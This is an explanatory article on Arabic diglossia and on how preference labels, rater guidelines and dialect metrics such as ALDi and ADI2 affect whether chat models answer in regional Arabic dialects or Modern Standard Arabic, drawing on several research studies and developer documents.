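# Dialectal Arabic and Modern Standard Arabic in preference judgments for chat models

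## Arabic varieties and how preference training works

Arabic speakers grow up with a regional dialect and learn a second variety, Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), at school. A chatbot's Arabic answer may use either variety or a mixture of the two. A person who compares two answers therefore judges the variety along with the content, even if nobody asked them to. Developers train chat models on large numbers of these comparisons, so a preference for one variety can carry over into the Arabic that the model writes.

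### Two varieties and the range between them

Linguists call this situation diglossia, in which a community uses one variety of a language for formal purposes and another for everyday ones. Charles Ferguson described it in a 1959 article, with Arabic, Modern Greek, Swiss German and Haitian Creole as his defining cases. In his definition, reproduced on the web page *Ferguson's original formulation*, people speak their "primary dialects" and learn the formal variety largely through schooling. They use the formal variety for writing and formal speech, but no section of the community uses it for ordinary conversation. Negadi's lecture notes list the nine points on which Ferguson compared the two varieties, including function, prestige, literary heritage and how people acquire each variety. Prestige bears most directly on judgments of quality. Ferguson observed that educated Arabs would often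 claim never to use dialect, although they used it constantly in conversation. People who score chatbot answers may share this attitude.

Later linguists described a range of levels rather than Ferguson's two compartments, as Badawi did for Egypt in 1973. *ALDi* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2023) illustrates the range with four versions of "the man cheered us". The MSA version puts the verb first (أسعدنا الرجل). A lightly Egyptian version puts the subject first and adds one letter to the noun to match the Egyptian pronunciation (الراجل أسعدنا). The last two versions move progressively further from MSA, first with a colloquial verb (الراجل بسطنا) and then with a more local one (الراجل شهيصنا).

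Speakers move along this range within a single occasion. Keleg and colleagues analysed transcripts of 659 speeches by the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi. In one, he read a prepared statement to the press in MSA, tried to answer a question about gas prices in MSA but slid into a mixture of MSA and Egyptian Arabic, then answered a question about human rights in speech much closer to Egyptian. The occasion was formal throughout, so the researchers treat dialectness and formality as related but separate.

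### The dialect groups and their speakers

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) usually group the dialects by region. The Nile group contains Egyptian and Sudanese Arabic. Levantine covers Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. Gulf Arabic covers Saudi Arabia, its smaller neighbours and, on many lists, Iraq. Maghrebi runs from Libya to Morocco and Mauritania. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2025) points out that there is no canonical grouping. Some lists give Yemen, Djibouti and Somalia a group of their own.

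The varieties can lie far apart. Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues (2024), in *AL-QASIDA*, a test suite for dialect in language models, give the sentence "I want to tell you something very good" in three varieties that share no word:

| Variety | Sentence | In Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| MSA | أريد أن أخبرك بشيء جيد جداً | uridu an ukhbiraka bi-shay' jayyid jiddan |
| Egyptian | عايز اقلك حاجة كويسة أوي | ayiz a'ullak haga kwayyisa awi |
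| Jordanian | بدي قولك اشي كتير منيح | biddi qullak ishi ktir mnih |

The example is extreme, and many other sentences are the same from one country to the next. But speakers of distant dialects can fail to understand each other. Robinson and colleagues repeat an estimate that Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are about as mutually intelligible as Spanish and Romanian.

Nobody speaks MSA as a first language, so how well people know it depends on schooling. Many people who had little access to education are not proficient in MSA, and Robinson and colleagues warn that chatbots which work well only in MSA will mostly serve the better-off. Educated speakers read and understand MSA, but most do not find it natural to speak without preparation. An MSA reply to a casual message in dialect can therefore be hard to understand for users with little schooling and sound stiff to those with more.

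Dialectal Arabic also has no standard spelling. Schools teach MSA spelling, while people who write in dialect spell by ear or borrow the MSA form of a related word. Egyptians write *awi* ("very") as أوي, اوي or قوي, and no authoritative dictionary settles which is correct. Some people write Arabic in Latin letters and digits, known as Arabizi, which is common in the Maghreb and less so in Lebanon and Egypt. Someone scoring a dialectal answer may therefore find its spelling odd but have no rule to check it against.

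### From text predictor to chat model

In pretraining, the developer of a chat model has a neural network predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and adjusts the network to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue a text fluently, but it does not consistently answer questions. In instruction tuning, the developer teaches it to do so by continuing the training on prompts paired with good answers.

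Preference training comes next. The model produces two answers to one prompt, and a rater marks the better one. The prompt, answers and label make up a preference pair. The developer uses many thousands of these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, with higher scores for the kinds of answers raters preferred. In the last step, optimisation, the chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the chat model directly on the pairs. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

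Take an Egyptian user who asks how to get a coffee stain out of a white shirt:

إزاي أشيل بقعة القهوة من القميص الأبيض؟

The model produces two answers, and both of them mean "Wash the stain with cold water right away, then put a little vinegar on it." One is in MSA:

اغسل البقعة بالماء البارد فوراً، ثم ضع عليها قليلاً من الخل.

The other is in Egyptian:

اغسل البقعة بمية ساقعة على طول، وبعدين حط عليها شوية خل.

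The two answers give identical advice, so a rater who has to pick a winner can only go by the language. One rater picks the Egyptian answer because it matches the question. Another picks the MSA answer because it looks like proper writing. A third follows the guidelines, if they have a rule for this. The label records only which answer won, not why.

That omission matters for the reward model. If MSA answers win more often than their content deserves, the reward model can learn that features of MSA, such as a future prefix or the word *thumma* ("then"), predict a higher score. A dialectal answer then scores lower than an MSA answer with the same content, and this difference is the dialect penalty. Unlike the answers in the coffee stain example, the two answers in a real pair usually differ in content as well, so a developer who looks only at the labels cannot tell a preference for MSA from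 a preference for better advice that happened to be in MSA.

Variety also affects training before any rater sees an answer. Robinson and colleagues argue that pretraining text probably includes many dialects, whereas human-labelled post-training data is typically in MSA and newly collected data often has an official tone. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that this may make models reluctant to write dialect. Developers can also use preference training to favour dialect. *AMIYA Shared Task* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 contest in which a team from the National University of Singapore built preference pairs with software instead of raters. A classifier checked whether each answer was in the right dialect. If it was not, the team labelled it as the worse answer and its translation into the right dialect as the better one, so the labels in those pairs depended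 only on variety.

### Measuring how dialectal an answer is

Native speakers can judge which variety of Arabic an answer uses better than software can, but they cannot read the many thousands of answers in a model comparison, so researchers rely on automatic scores. One is the Arabic Level of Dialectness (ALDi), which Keleg and colleagues define as the extent to which a sentence diverges from the standard language. It runs from 0 for MSA to 1 for fully dialectal text.

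The ALDi scores are based on existing human ratings of 127,835 comments and article sentences from Egyptian, Jordanian and Saudi newspapers. Annotators had rated each text on a four-step scale: MSA, little dialect, mixed, mostly dialect. Keleg and colleagues converted the steps to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and averaged the three or more ratings of each text. If two annotators chose MSA and a third chose little dialect, the score is about 0.11. Mekky, El Zeftawy and colleagues (2026) later treated texts below that value as MSA in *Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification*. Keleg and colleagues also trained an Arabic language model to predict the average for new sentences. Its root-mean-square error on unseen text was 0.18, about half a step on the scale.

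Robinson and colleagues print a conversation in which a user greeted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, in Egyptian Arabic. The greeting had an ALDi score of 0.97, and the reply scored 0.19. The user's next question scored 0.93, and the answer scored 0. When the user explicitly asked for Egyptian, the reply scored 0.64 overall, but its first three words scored 0.93 and the rest, which returned to MSA, scored 0.09. The user was not satisfied until the fourteenth message of the conversation, which scored 0.75. One conversation cannot establish how often this happens, but it shows that a middling ALDi score may come from a sentence that switches variety partway through.

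Another weakness of the score is that it reacts more strongly to some features than to others. In test sentences by Keleg and colleagues, Egyptian negation raised the score to about 0.9, but an Egyptian passive verb raised it only to 0.36. Speakers of different dialects also use the scale differently. In their 2025 study, Keleg and colleagues asked annotators from 11 countries to rate tweets that were valid in their own dialects. On tweets that both groups accepted, Maghrebi annotators gave ratings 0.13 lower on average than Levantine annotators, and 0.14 lower than annotators from the Gulf and Yemen. With three annotators per country, the researchers could test differences between regions but not between individual countries. The regional differences are large enough that an ALDi of 0.6 may mean something different to a Moroccan than to a Saudi.

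### Naming the country, and the trouble with one label

ALDi measures how far a text is from MSA but not which dialect it is in, so Moroccan and Syrian text can get the same score. To identify an answer's dialect, researchers use country-level dialect identification, in which a classifier assigns each country a probability for a given sentence. For years, researchers labeled each training sentence for these classifiers with exactly one country, often the one a tweet was posted from. Under that method, tweets by an Egyptian living in Kuwait are labeled as Kuwaiti Arabic. The larger problem is that many sentences are the same in the dialects of several countries. In one collection of translations, "Where is the station?" is translated as وين المحطة؟ for 12 countries, from Tunisia to Oman.

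With one label per sentence, a classifier that picks a different but equally valid country gets an error mark. Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, work out the ceiling that follows. Suppose 40% of the sentences in a test are valid in two dialects and carry the label of only one. A perfect model gets the other 60% right and can only guess on these, so it expects to win half of them, and its accuracy stops at 60 + 20 = 80%. In general, sentences valid in *n* dialects contribute only one *n*th of their share:

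maximum accuracy = P₁ + P₂/2 + P₃/3 + …

where Pₙ is the percentage of sentences valid in exactly *n* dialects.

Keleg and Magdy then showed native speakers of seven dialects 490 sentences that a classifier had supposedly mislabeled. The speakers judged 325 of them (66%) valid in the dialect the classifier had chosen. Only one speaker judged each dialect, so the exact figure is uncertain. The 2025 study, which used a majority vote of three annotators per country, supports the finding. Of its 978 dialectal tweets, 56% were valid in more than one region, and 12% were valid in all of the study's five regions. Short sentences explain only part of this overlap. The number of countries in which a tweet was valid correlated more strongly with its ALDi score (−0.52) than with its length (−0.28).

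The remedy is to allow several labels. *NADI 2024* (2024) describes the fifth contest in a series on dialect identification. Annotators judged whether a speaker from their own country could have written each tweet, so one tweet can be labeled with many countries. Such labels are expensive, and classifiers still predict them imperfectly. The best system from Mekky and colleagues scored 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed countries and wrongly added ones, up from 0.55 for the strongest earlier system.

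### ADI2

Robinson and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, ADI2, for how well an answer hits a target dialect:

ADI2 = ALDi × probability of the target country

If an answer has an ALDi of 0.8 and the classifier gives Egypt a probability of 0.5, its ADI2 for Egyptian is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A fluent MSA answer with an ALDi of 0.01 scores at most 0.01 for any country. The multiplication is necessary because the classifier assigns probabilities only to countries, not to MSA. Robinson and colleagues also delete any copy of the prompt from the answer before scoring it, because some models repeat the prompt and would otherwise get credit for the user's dialect.

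An ADI2 score of 0.4 can come from strongly dialectal text that two countries share (0.8 × 0.5) or from text that is more than half MSA but unmistakably Egyptian (0.4 × 1.0). The classifier behind ADI2 was also trained on single labels, so it splits the probability between neighbouring countries when a text fits more than one. If an answer has an ALDi of 0.8 and is equally good Syrian and Palestinian, and the classifier gives each country 0.5, the answer scores 0.4 as Syrian, although a Syrian would find nothing wrong with it. Robinson and colleagues therefore also report a regional version, which adds up the probabilities of all countries in the region before multiplying by ALDi. With this version, the same answer scores 0.8 as Levantine.

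Comparisons between dialects suffer most from this competition. In the AMIYA contest, which used ADI2, the best average for Moroccan was 70.1% and the best for Palestinian was 13.3%. Part of that gap probably comes from the measure, because Levantine sentences overlap with other regions far more than Maghrebi ones do, though the systems may well have been worse at Palestinian too. ADI2 also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or reads well. Native speakers who checked the AMIYA outputs found that some systems had learned to produce dialectal words and phrases at the expense of fluency or coherence.

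## Whether a good answer uses the user's dialect or Standard Arabic

ADI2 measures how close an answer is to a chosen dialect, but someone first has to decide whether the answer should be in dialect at all and, if so, which one. The three raters in the coffee stain example reached three different judgments because nobody had decided this for them.

A developer who wants consistent labels could give raters one of three rules. Under the MSA rule, raters prefer the answer in MSA, whichever variety the user wrote in. Under mirroring, they prefer the answer in the user's own variety. Under the genre rule, the preferred variety depends on the request, so a letter to a judge should be in MSA and a chat about dinner in dialect. All three rules apply only when the answers are otherwise about equally good, so that raters don't reward bad advice for being in the right variety.

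### The case for always using MSA

A model that writes only MSA can serve educated readers from Morocco to Oman. The developer needs to test only one kind of Arabic, and a user can forward an answer to a colleague in another country without rewriting it. MSA also has a standard spelling, so a rater can tell a misspelling from a regional variant.

*From Multiple-Choice to Extractive QA* (2024), a paper on question answering in English and Arabic, says the "common wisdom" in Arabic NLP is that systems should handle dialect in questions but write mainly in MSA. Its reason is that MSA has more trusted content, while dialect dominates social media. This reasoning suits extractive question answering, the paper's own task, because the system copies its answer from a passage, so an MSA passage yields an MSA answer. But a chat model composes its own sentences, so it can take a fact from an MSA encyclopedia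 and explain it in Egyptian Arabic.

A better reason for caution is that a model can get a dialect wrong. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) compares the probabilities that language models assign to sentences with features of Cairene Arabic, the prestigious dialect of the Egyptian capital, and Sa'idi, the dialect of Upper Egypt. Four models, including NileChat, which had extra pretraining on Egyptian Arabic, favoured Cairene about 80% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a multilingual model, favoured it 50% of the time. Sa'idi sentences still ranked above ungrammatical ones, but a Cairene feature that was out of place could outrank a Sa'idi feature that fitted.

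Although those probabilities are not chatbot answers, they suggest that a model that tries to mirror a user from Upper Egypt will tend to write in Cairene Arabic. The user may take that as a correction of the way she speaks, whereas an MSA answer favours no region.

Answering in dialect also risks striking the wrong tone. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (Keleg, 2025), a position paper, cites a 2022 paper by Bergman and Diab on hate speech labeling, in which Arabic-speaking annotators were harsher on posts in dialects they did not speak. If readers treat chatbots the same way, a joke in slightly the wrong dialect could come across as an insult, while the MSA version would only have been dull. This is a guess, since the annotators were judging posts by people.

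These objections weigh less as models improve. For AL-QASIDA, Robinson and colleagues compared native speakers' fluency ratings with how dialectal the text was and found no perceptible loss of fluency in more dialectal output. Training for dialect can go wrong, as it did for some systems in the AMIYA contest that picked up dialect words but lost coherence. But once a model writes Egyptian Arabic well, concern about quality is no longer a reason to answer Egyptians in MSA. Any version of the MSA rule also fails when users explicitly ask for dialect, as they do when they want a wedding toast or a line of film dialogue.

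### The case for mirroring

Robinson and colleagues point out that MSA replies to casual messages sound stiff even to educated users. A friend who answered a text message in the Arabic of news bulletins would seem to be joking or angry.

The more serious argument is about fairness, since chatbots that work well only in MSA mostly serve the better-off. Bergman and Diab, whom Robinson and colleagues cite on this point, urged researchers to stop treating Arabic as a "monolith" and to stop supporting only MSA. Under the MSA rule, a user with little schooling who asks about her medicine in dialect may struggle to read an answer that a university graduate would read easily.

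Answers in MSA suit many people who type questions to a chatbot, because they learned to read in MSA. But some people who can read a headline cannot comfortably follow a page of dosage instructions, and voice assistants also reach people who do not read at all.

Mirroring is also easy to apply, because the rater doesn't have to decide which subjects are formal. The user's message is often the only evidence a model has about the user, and it shows at least one variety that the user can use.

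Mirroring assumes that people want an answer in the variety they wrote in, but people do not always match each other when they write. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026), a survey of Arabic speakers from several countries, asked which script people would use to reply to a message in Arabizi and to one in Arabic script. Algerian and Lebanese respondents tended to match the other person. Egyptians leaned towards Arabic script in both cases, while Tunisians and Moroccans were more likely than the rest to use Arabizi in both. The questions were about script between people, so they give little direct evidence about which variety a chatbot should use. Still, if matching is a habit in Lebanon and not in Egypt, a developer should not assume that every Arabic speaker expects it.

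Users may also write in a variety they don't prefer. Someone who expects a chatbot to misunderstand Sudanese Arabic may write in MSA from the start. The model then replies in MSA, so the user never finds out that Sudanese would have worked, and in the developer's records she appears to prefer MSA.

### Letting the request and the genre decide

The genre rule follows the division between formal and everyday language that speakers already observe under diglossia. *Context-Aware Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation with Interactive Region and Register Selection* (2026) puts religion on the formal side, where Classical Arabic, the older language of the Quran, is used alongside MSA. A model that kept to this division would use dialect to talk with a user about dinner and MSA to address a court.

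Keleg mainly criticizes developers for treating Arabs as one group with one culture. He makes a similar point about language, suggesting that the same speaker may prefer MSA in one context, the local dialect in another, and English or French in yet another. If he is right, knowing a user's country or what she wrote last time is not enough to choose a variety.

The rule is hard to apply to chat, which is both written and conversational. Raters will expect MSA if they think of it as writing and dialect if they think of it as talk. Dialect also appears in formal genres. The training data that Robinson and colleagues supplied for AMIYA includes 189,000 articles from Goud, a Moroccan news site that publishes in Moroccan Arabic as well as MSA. Wikipedia has Egyptian and Moroccan editions alongside its MSA one. Some readers evidently accept dialect in news and encyclopedia articles, genres that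 most guidelines would assign to MSA.

A genre rule also lets researchers decide on speakers' behalf what a dialect is good for. Keleg describes a 2024 project in which Shang and colleagues adapted school exam questions to Moroccan Arabic and discarded those they considered "too technical" and "beyond the user's needs" for a model that answers in Moroccan. Keleg objects that this was a preconception about the users. A rater could make the same mistake by marking down a physics explanation in Moroccan because physics feels like a subject for MSA, even though a teenager stuck on her homework may want that explanation.

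A rule for choosing between dialect and MSA works better if it separates documents from explanations of them. Readers expect a contract to be in MSA. But a tenant who asks what his contract obliges him to do wants a conversation about it, and the contract's formality is no reason to avoid his dialect.

### One Egyptian user, three requests

Suppose an Egyptian woman writes to a chatbot three times in one day, always in Egyptian. She asks for advice after a quarrel with her sister, for a complaint to the ministry about her electricity bill, and for the meaning of a Quranic verse. Applied literally, the rules favour these answers:

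| Request | MSA rule | Mirroring | Genre rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | Advice in MSA | Advice in Egyptian | Advice in Egyptian |
| Complaint | Letter and instructions in MSA | Letter and instructions in Egyptian | Letter in MSA, instructions in Egyptian |
| Verse | Explanation in MSA | Explanation in Egyptian | Depends on how the rater classifies it |

Her message about the quarrel reads:

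اتخانقت مع أختي ومش عارفة أصالحها إزاي

("I had a fight with my sister and I don't know how to make up with her.") An MSA answer might begin:

اعتذري لها أولاً، ثم استمعي إلى وجهة نظرها.

The Egyptian version would be:

اعتذري لها الأول، وبعدين اسمعي وجهة نظرها.

Both sentences mean "Apologise to her first, then listen to her side," and both are clear. The MSA rule does worst on this request because the user is upset and is asking for something like a friend's advice, and the MSA sentence sounds like a leaflet.

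The complaint is the hardest for mirroring. The user wrote in Egyptian, but the reader of the letter will be a civil servant, who may not take a complaint in dialect seriously. A defender of mirroring can deal with this by applying it only to the sentences that address the user. The letter would then open in MSA:

أتقدم إلى سيادتكم بهذه الشكوى بشأن خطأ في فاتورة الكهرباء.

("I submit this complaint to you concerning an error in the electricity bill.") A note below it would be in Egyptian:

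حطي رقم العداد هنا وابعتي معاها صورة الفاتورة.

("Put the meter number here and send a photo of the bill with it.") With this amendment, mirroring and the genre rule lead to the same answer, but automatic scores would undervalue it because most of the text is MSA. Its ALDi score would be low, and a developer who relied on ADI2 would count a good answer as a failure to write Egyptian.

Under any rule, the model has to quote the verse, «إن مع العسر يسراً» ("with hardship comes ease"), in its original wording, so the choice of variety applies only to the explanation. The case for MSA is that religious writing uses it, terms keep their established meanings, and some believers would find a colloquial explanation disrespectful. But the user is asking because the old wording is unclear to her, and an explanation in a similar style may not help. Under the genre rule, a rater who treats the answer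 as a religious text will pick MSA and one who treats it as an explanation will pick Egyptian, so the guidelines have to specify which it is. Developers tend to assume that religious topics interest users across the whole Arab world, and Keleg wants them to first find out whether people in each region would rely on a chatbot for these topics at all.

### What speakers say they want

The evidence on this is thin, and most of it answers a slightly different question. The closest study is by Bencherrat and Baghor (2025), in *Language and artificial intelligence in Arab societies*. The two researchers, from the University of Tlemcen in Algeria, interviewed 15 users of AI tools from Algeria, Egypt, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Tunisia between October 2024 and March 2025. The participants' views included these:

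| View | Participants, of 15 |
|---|---|
| AI tools are good with MSA | 13 |
| Developers should include local dialects in training | 11 |
| AI tools are weak with local dialects | 10 |
| AI tools impose a uniform formal style | 10 |
| AI tools address an elite or idealized user | 9 |
| AI tools are biased toward MSA | 8 |
| AI tools can understand the local dialect | 3 |

Participants were dissatisfied with how AI tools handle dialect, but the published figures do not include a direct choice between a dialectal and an MSA answer. Someone could want a model to understand Algerian Arabic and still prefer to read its replies in MSA. Keleg points to a 2024 study by Blaschke and colleagues as a starting point for Arabic. The study analysed whether German users wanted language technology to accept their local varieties as input or produce them as output.

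Bencherrat and Baghor chose active users, mostly students, translators, bloggers and other content creators, who are probably more comfortable in MSA than the average speaker. Nine of the 15 used AI to correct their language and 12 to translate, and these tasks often call for a formal answer. The researchers offer the figures only as illustrations of tendencies. The low figure for understanding may also be misleading. AL-QASIDA showed that models understand dialect better than they write it, so a user who asks in dialect and gets MSA back may conclude that the model didn't understand the question.

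Studies of earlier talking machines address the question only indirectly. *Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech* reports an experiment with 32 people in which robots spoke either MSA or the local dialect. Displays of practical knowledge and rhetorical skill mattered most to a robot's credibility when it spoke the dialect. This result concerns what makes a robot believable in each variety, but people can find a speaker credible without preferring to talk to it.

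*Arabic Chatbot Technologies in Education* (2025) reviews ten educational chatbots. Developers evaluated most of them by user satisfaction. Nearly all the chatbots used only MSA, though one also supported Classical Arabic and another used Saudi dialect. The satisfaction results are therefore little evidence of which variety students prefer, since students who were happy with an MSA tutor had no dialectal version to compare it with.

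Mirroring the user's dialect is more promising in health, since people are likely to describe pain or fear in the language they use at home. *Design and Evaluation of a Culturally Adapted Multimodal Virtual Agent* (2026) presents Molhim, an agent that screens Saudi users for post-traumatic stress disorder. It cites two earlier conversational agents, Nabiha and OlloBot, as evidence that adapting to dialect makes such systems more accessible and engaging. Those are good reasons to offer dialect, but a rater can't infer from them which of two answers a given user would have picked.

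General collections of human preferences barely include Arabs. Keleg looked at PRISM, a dataset meant to gather opinions on chatbots from many cultures. Of its 1,500 participants, 51 lived in the Middle East, 47 of them in Israel. One lived in Sudan and one in Kuwait. Only 14 participants described themselves as Middle Eastern or Arab. Keleg therefore calls for a study of which language varieties, including English and French, Arabic speakers use with technology and in which contexts.

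### What developers have published

The plainest rule for mirroring the user's dialect comes from a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. xAI publishes the prompts for its chatbot, Grok. According to a copy of a Grok prompt that circulates online, Grok should reply in the user's language, regional or hybrid dialect, and alphabet unless the user asks otherwise. A Moroccan who writes in Arabizi should therefore get Arabizi back. The rule has no exception for formal documents, although a request for a letter to a ministry could count as asking otherwise. Developers revise these prompts often, so the current version may not include the rule.

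OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) is less specific. The company wants its systems to speak "in local languages and with local accents", and it allows local versions to change language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. By that standard, answers to the same question in Egyptian Arabic and MSA should contain the same facts, but either could be the right one.

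A local version of a chatbot may set the variety for a whole country. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes plans for a United Arab Emirates version that would be fluent in the local dialect. A person who worked on the project told Semafor that the UAE also hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. So a government may want dialect for reasons that have little to do with whether users understand MSA. Language variety is also tied to politics more generally. Keleg contrasts Arab nationalism, which stresses what Arabs share, with movements that stress separate national identities, and a user from either camp might see a chatbot's use of MSA or dialect as taking a side.

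A published rule may also apply to fewer people than it seems to. Anthropic's *System Prompts* page says that the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps do not apply to the interface that other companies use to build on Claude. If a developer put a dialect rule in such a prompt, the rule would not apply to customers of a bank that had built its own Arabic assistant on the same model.

Researchers who design tests also set rules about which variety a model should use. In AL-QASIDA, Robinson and colleagues turned dialectal versions of travel phrases, tweets, song lyrics and encyclopedia sentences into requests, and used ADI2 to score how well each model kept to the user's dialect. A model that answered the encyclopedia requests in MSA lost points, although a rater who matches the variety to the genre might have approved. AMIYA acknowledges that MSA is useful in many contexts, but it used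 the same measure to score the contest's dialect tasks. A developer who optimises for these tests has in effect adopted the rule that a model should answer in the user's dialect.

### When the model writes the dialect badly

A Moroccan who writes in Moroccan Arabic may have no good answer to choose from. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025) tests an Arabic-centred model through its chat service, HUMAIN Chat. The model often answered Moroccan prompts in generic MSA and sometimes misused regional words. Some Egyptian prompts also got polite MSA answers, but the model scored lower overall on Moroccan than on Egyptian or the Saudi dialects of Najd and the Hijaz.

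A rater might then have to compare fluent MSA with clumsy Moroccan. If the errors in the Moroccan answer obscure the advice, the MSA answer is better for a user who reads MSA, even though it doesn't mirror the user's dialect. If the errors are only a few odd words, a user with little schooling may still get more from the Moroccan answer. Switching to a dialect that the model writes better, such as Egyptian, is a poor solution because Moroccan and Egyptian are very different, and a Moroccan who finds MSA difficult may not find Egyptian any easier.

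The labels also affect later models. If raters choose MSA whenever the Moroccan is weak, the developer collects few examples in which Moroccan wins, so the next model gets little training to write it. If they always choose Moroccan, the developer may train a model that scatters Moroccan words through bad sentences, as happened with some AMIYA systems. Asking raters about dialect and fluency separately would avoid forcing both judgments into one label.

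### When the user mixes dialect and MSA

Many messages do not have a single variety to mirror. An Egyptian man might write:

أرغب في تقديم شكوى بس مش عارف أبدأ منين

The first half is MSA ("I wish to submit a complaint") and the second half is Egyptian ("but I don't know where to start"). A rater who thinks the reply should match the user's language could want the same mixture, or could want Egyptian because the man used it for his actual question. An automatic score does not settle this. Robinson and colleagues kept only sentences with an ALDi above 0.5 when they needed dialectal prompts for AMIYA. That is a sensible way to clean a dataset, but if the same cutoff determined the language of answers, one extra formal word could switch the whole reply from Egyptian to MSA.

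The genre rule works better here, because the formal half of the message is about a formal document. The man probably wrote "submit a complaint" in MSA because that is how offices phrase it. He is asking for guidance, so a reply in light Egyptian would suit him, with the official terms kept in MSA because he would need them at the ministry.

A developer could also let users choose. The translation system in *Context-Aware Dialectal Arabic Machine Translation with Interactive Region and Register Selection* has the user select a region and a level of formality before it translates. A chatbot could offer the same setting, so that raters would have to guess less about what a user wanted. They would still have to guess sometimes, because a user who had set the chatbot to Egyptian would still want a complaint it drafted for him to be in MSA.

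## How human raters score dialectal answers

Whichever rule a developer chooses, raters have to apply it to thousands of answers. The prompts, the choice of raters, the guidelines, the scale, and the method of combining raters' scores into one label can each shift the result for or against dialect. Researchers designed some of the forms below for rating translations, which always have a target dialect. Someone rating a chatbot may first have to work out which variety the answer should be in.

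### Prompts that carry the wrong label

A rater who applies mirroring needs to know which variety the user wrote in, and dataset labels for this are often wrong. Palm is a collection of Arabic prompts and answers from all 22 Arab countries, in MSA and in dialect. When Robinson and colleagues took test prompts for AMIYA from it, they found that many sentences labeled as dialect were MSA, so they kept only sentences with an ALDi score above 0.5. This left 649 Moroccan prompts, 419 Palestinian, 283 Egyptian, 181 Syrian and 141 Saudi, and a native speaker checked some of them.

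If a prompt labeled "Syrian" is actually written in MSA, a rater who goes by the label will prefer a Syrian answer, while one who goes by the text will prefer MSA. Both are applying mirroring, the principle that an answer should match the prompt's variety of Arabic, but to the developer their ratings look like a disagreement about quality.

Part of FLORES+, a widely used translation test, has the same problem as Palm. *Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026), a set of conversations translated into the dialects of 13 countries, cites a report that the Moroccan part of FLORES+ is essentially MSA. AMIYA took another 200 prompts per dialect from an earlier release, FLORES-200, but Robinson and colleagues describe the ALDi filter only for Palm.

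### Matching raters to dialects

A native speaker of Arabic is not necessarily a native speaker of the dialect in the answer. Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025), in *DIALECTALARABICMMLU*, had teams translate 3,135 multiple-choice questions into five dialects and published a table of who worked on each:

| Dialect of the translations | Native dialects of the team |
|---|---|
| Moroccan | Moroccan (4 people) |
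| Syrian | Syrian (4) |
| Egyptian | Egyptian (2), Syrian (1) |
| Saudi | Syrian (3) |
| Emirati | Palestinian (3) |

The teams had 16 people in all, because one Syrian worked on both the Syrian and Saudi teams. Seven of the 16 worked on a dialect that was not their own. According to the researchers, those seven had lived in the country where the dialect is spoken for 13 to 24 years. The project's workflow description specifies native speakers as reviewers, but the Saudi and Emirati teams had no native speakers.

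These people were translating and checking questions, not rating chatbots, but a preference project that recruited the same way would have the same weakness. A Palestinian who has lived in Dubai for 15 years will easily understand an Emirati answer but may not notice that one of its words is more Saudi than Emirati.

When native speakers checked a sample of 32 questions per dialect, they gave the Emirati translations the lowest average score, 3.94 out of 5. A further analysis found that some of these translations favoured Saudi words over more common local ones. The Saudi translations scored higher, although a team of Syrians produced them. Being a native speaker evidently doesn't guarantee careful work. Like the Emirati translations, the Syrian ones needed a second round of revision, partly because some of the native Syrian translators had conveyed the general idea instead of the text.

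The human evaluation in AMIYA had a milder mismatch between rater and dialect. A Jordanian who had lived in Syria for many years rated both the Palestinian and the Syrian outputs. Levantine dialects overlap heavily, so the rater could judge most sentences well, but could easily miss a Jordanian word in an answer that should be Palestinian.

Even a rater from the right country may speak differently from the writer. For *Alexandria*, El Mekki and colleagues had a second person from the same country review each translation. Reviewers could correct punctuation and typing errors in regional dialects other than their own, but they could not change the vocabulary. One revised Saudi sentence shows why such a rule is useful. The translator had written الماي for "water", which is usual on the Gulf coast, and the revised version has الموية, which is usual in Riyadh and Jeddah, though both words are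 Saudi Arabic. Without a similar rule, a chatbot rater could mark an answer down only because it comes from another part of the country.

### Forms that do not ask about variety

Some studies avoid the choice between MSA and dialect by using only one of them. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel and colleagues, 2026) presents ArabPref, a preference dataset about social norms in the 22 countries of the Arab League. All of its Arabic pairs, 15,530 for training and 2,964 for testing, are in MSA. Each pair contrasts behaviour that people in a given country approve of with behaviour they would discourage, on subjects such as alcohol, business dress and holding hands in public.

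The raters checked existing labels. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the pairs in English from travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing collection of cultural descriptions. For the test set, 40 annotators, two or three for each country, confirmed that the behaviour labelled "preferred" was preferred in that country. Native speakers then checked the MSA translations for fluency, naturalness and meaning, and removed poor ones.

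Both answers in every Arabic pair are in MSA, so a preference for MSA or dialect cannot affect which one wins. This suits a study of culture, because a preference for MSA cannot be mistaken for a preference about manners. But the naturalness check only establishes that a sentence is natural MSA, and the labels don't show whether a Tunisian would rather have read the same advice in Tunisian Arabic.

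*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek et al., 2026) reports ratings of answers from six chat models to 1,623 prompts on sensitive subjects such as religion, family and politics. Three native speakers, typically from different regions, scored how appropriate each of the 9,738 answers was for an Arabic-speaking audience, from 1 (strongly inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate). The raters came from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria. They saw all six answers to a prompt together, spent about 25 minutes on them, and had to justify every score in writing.

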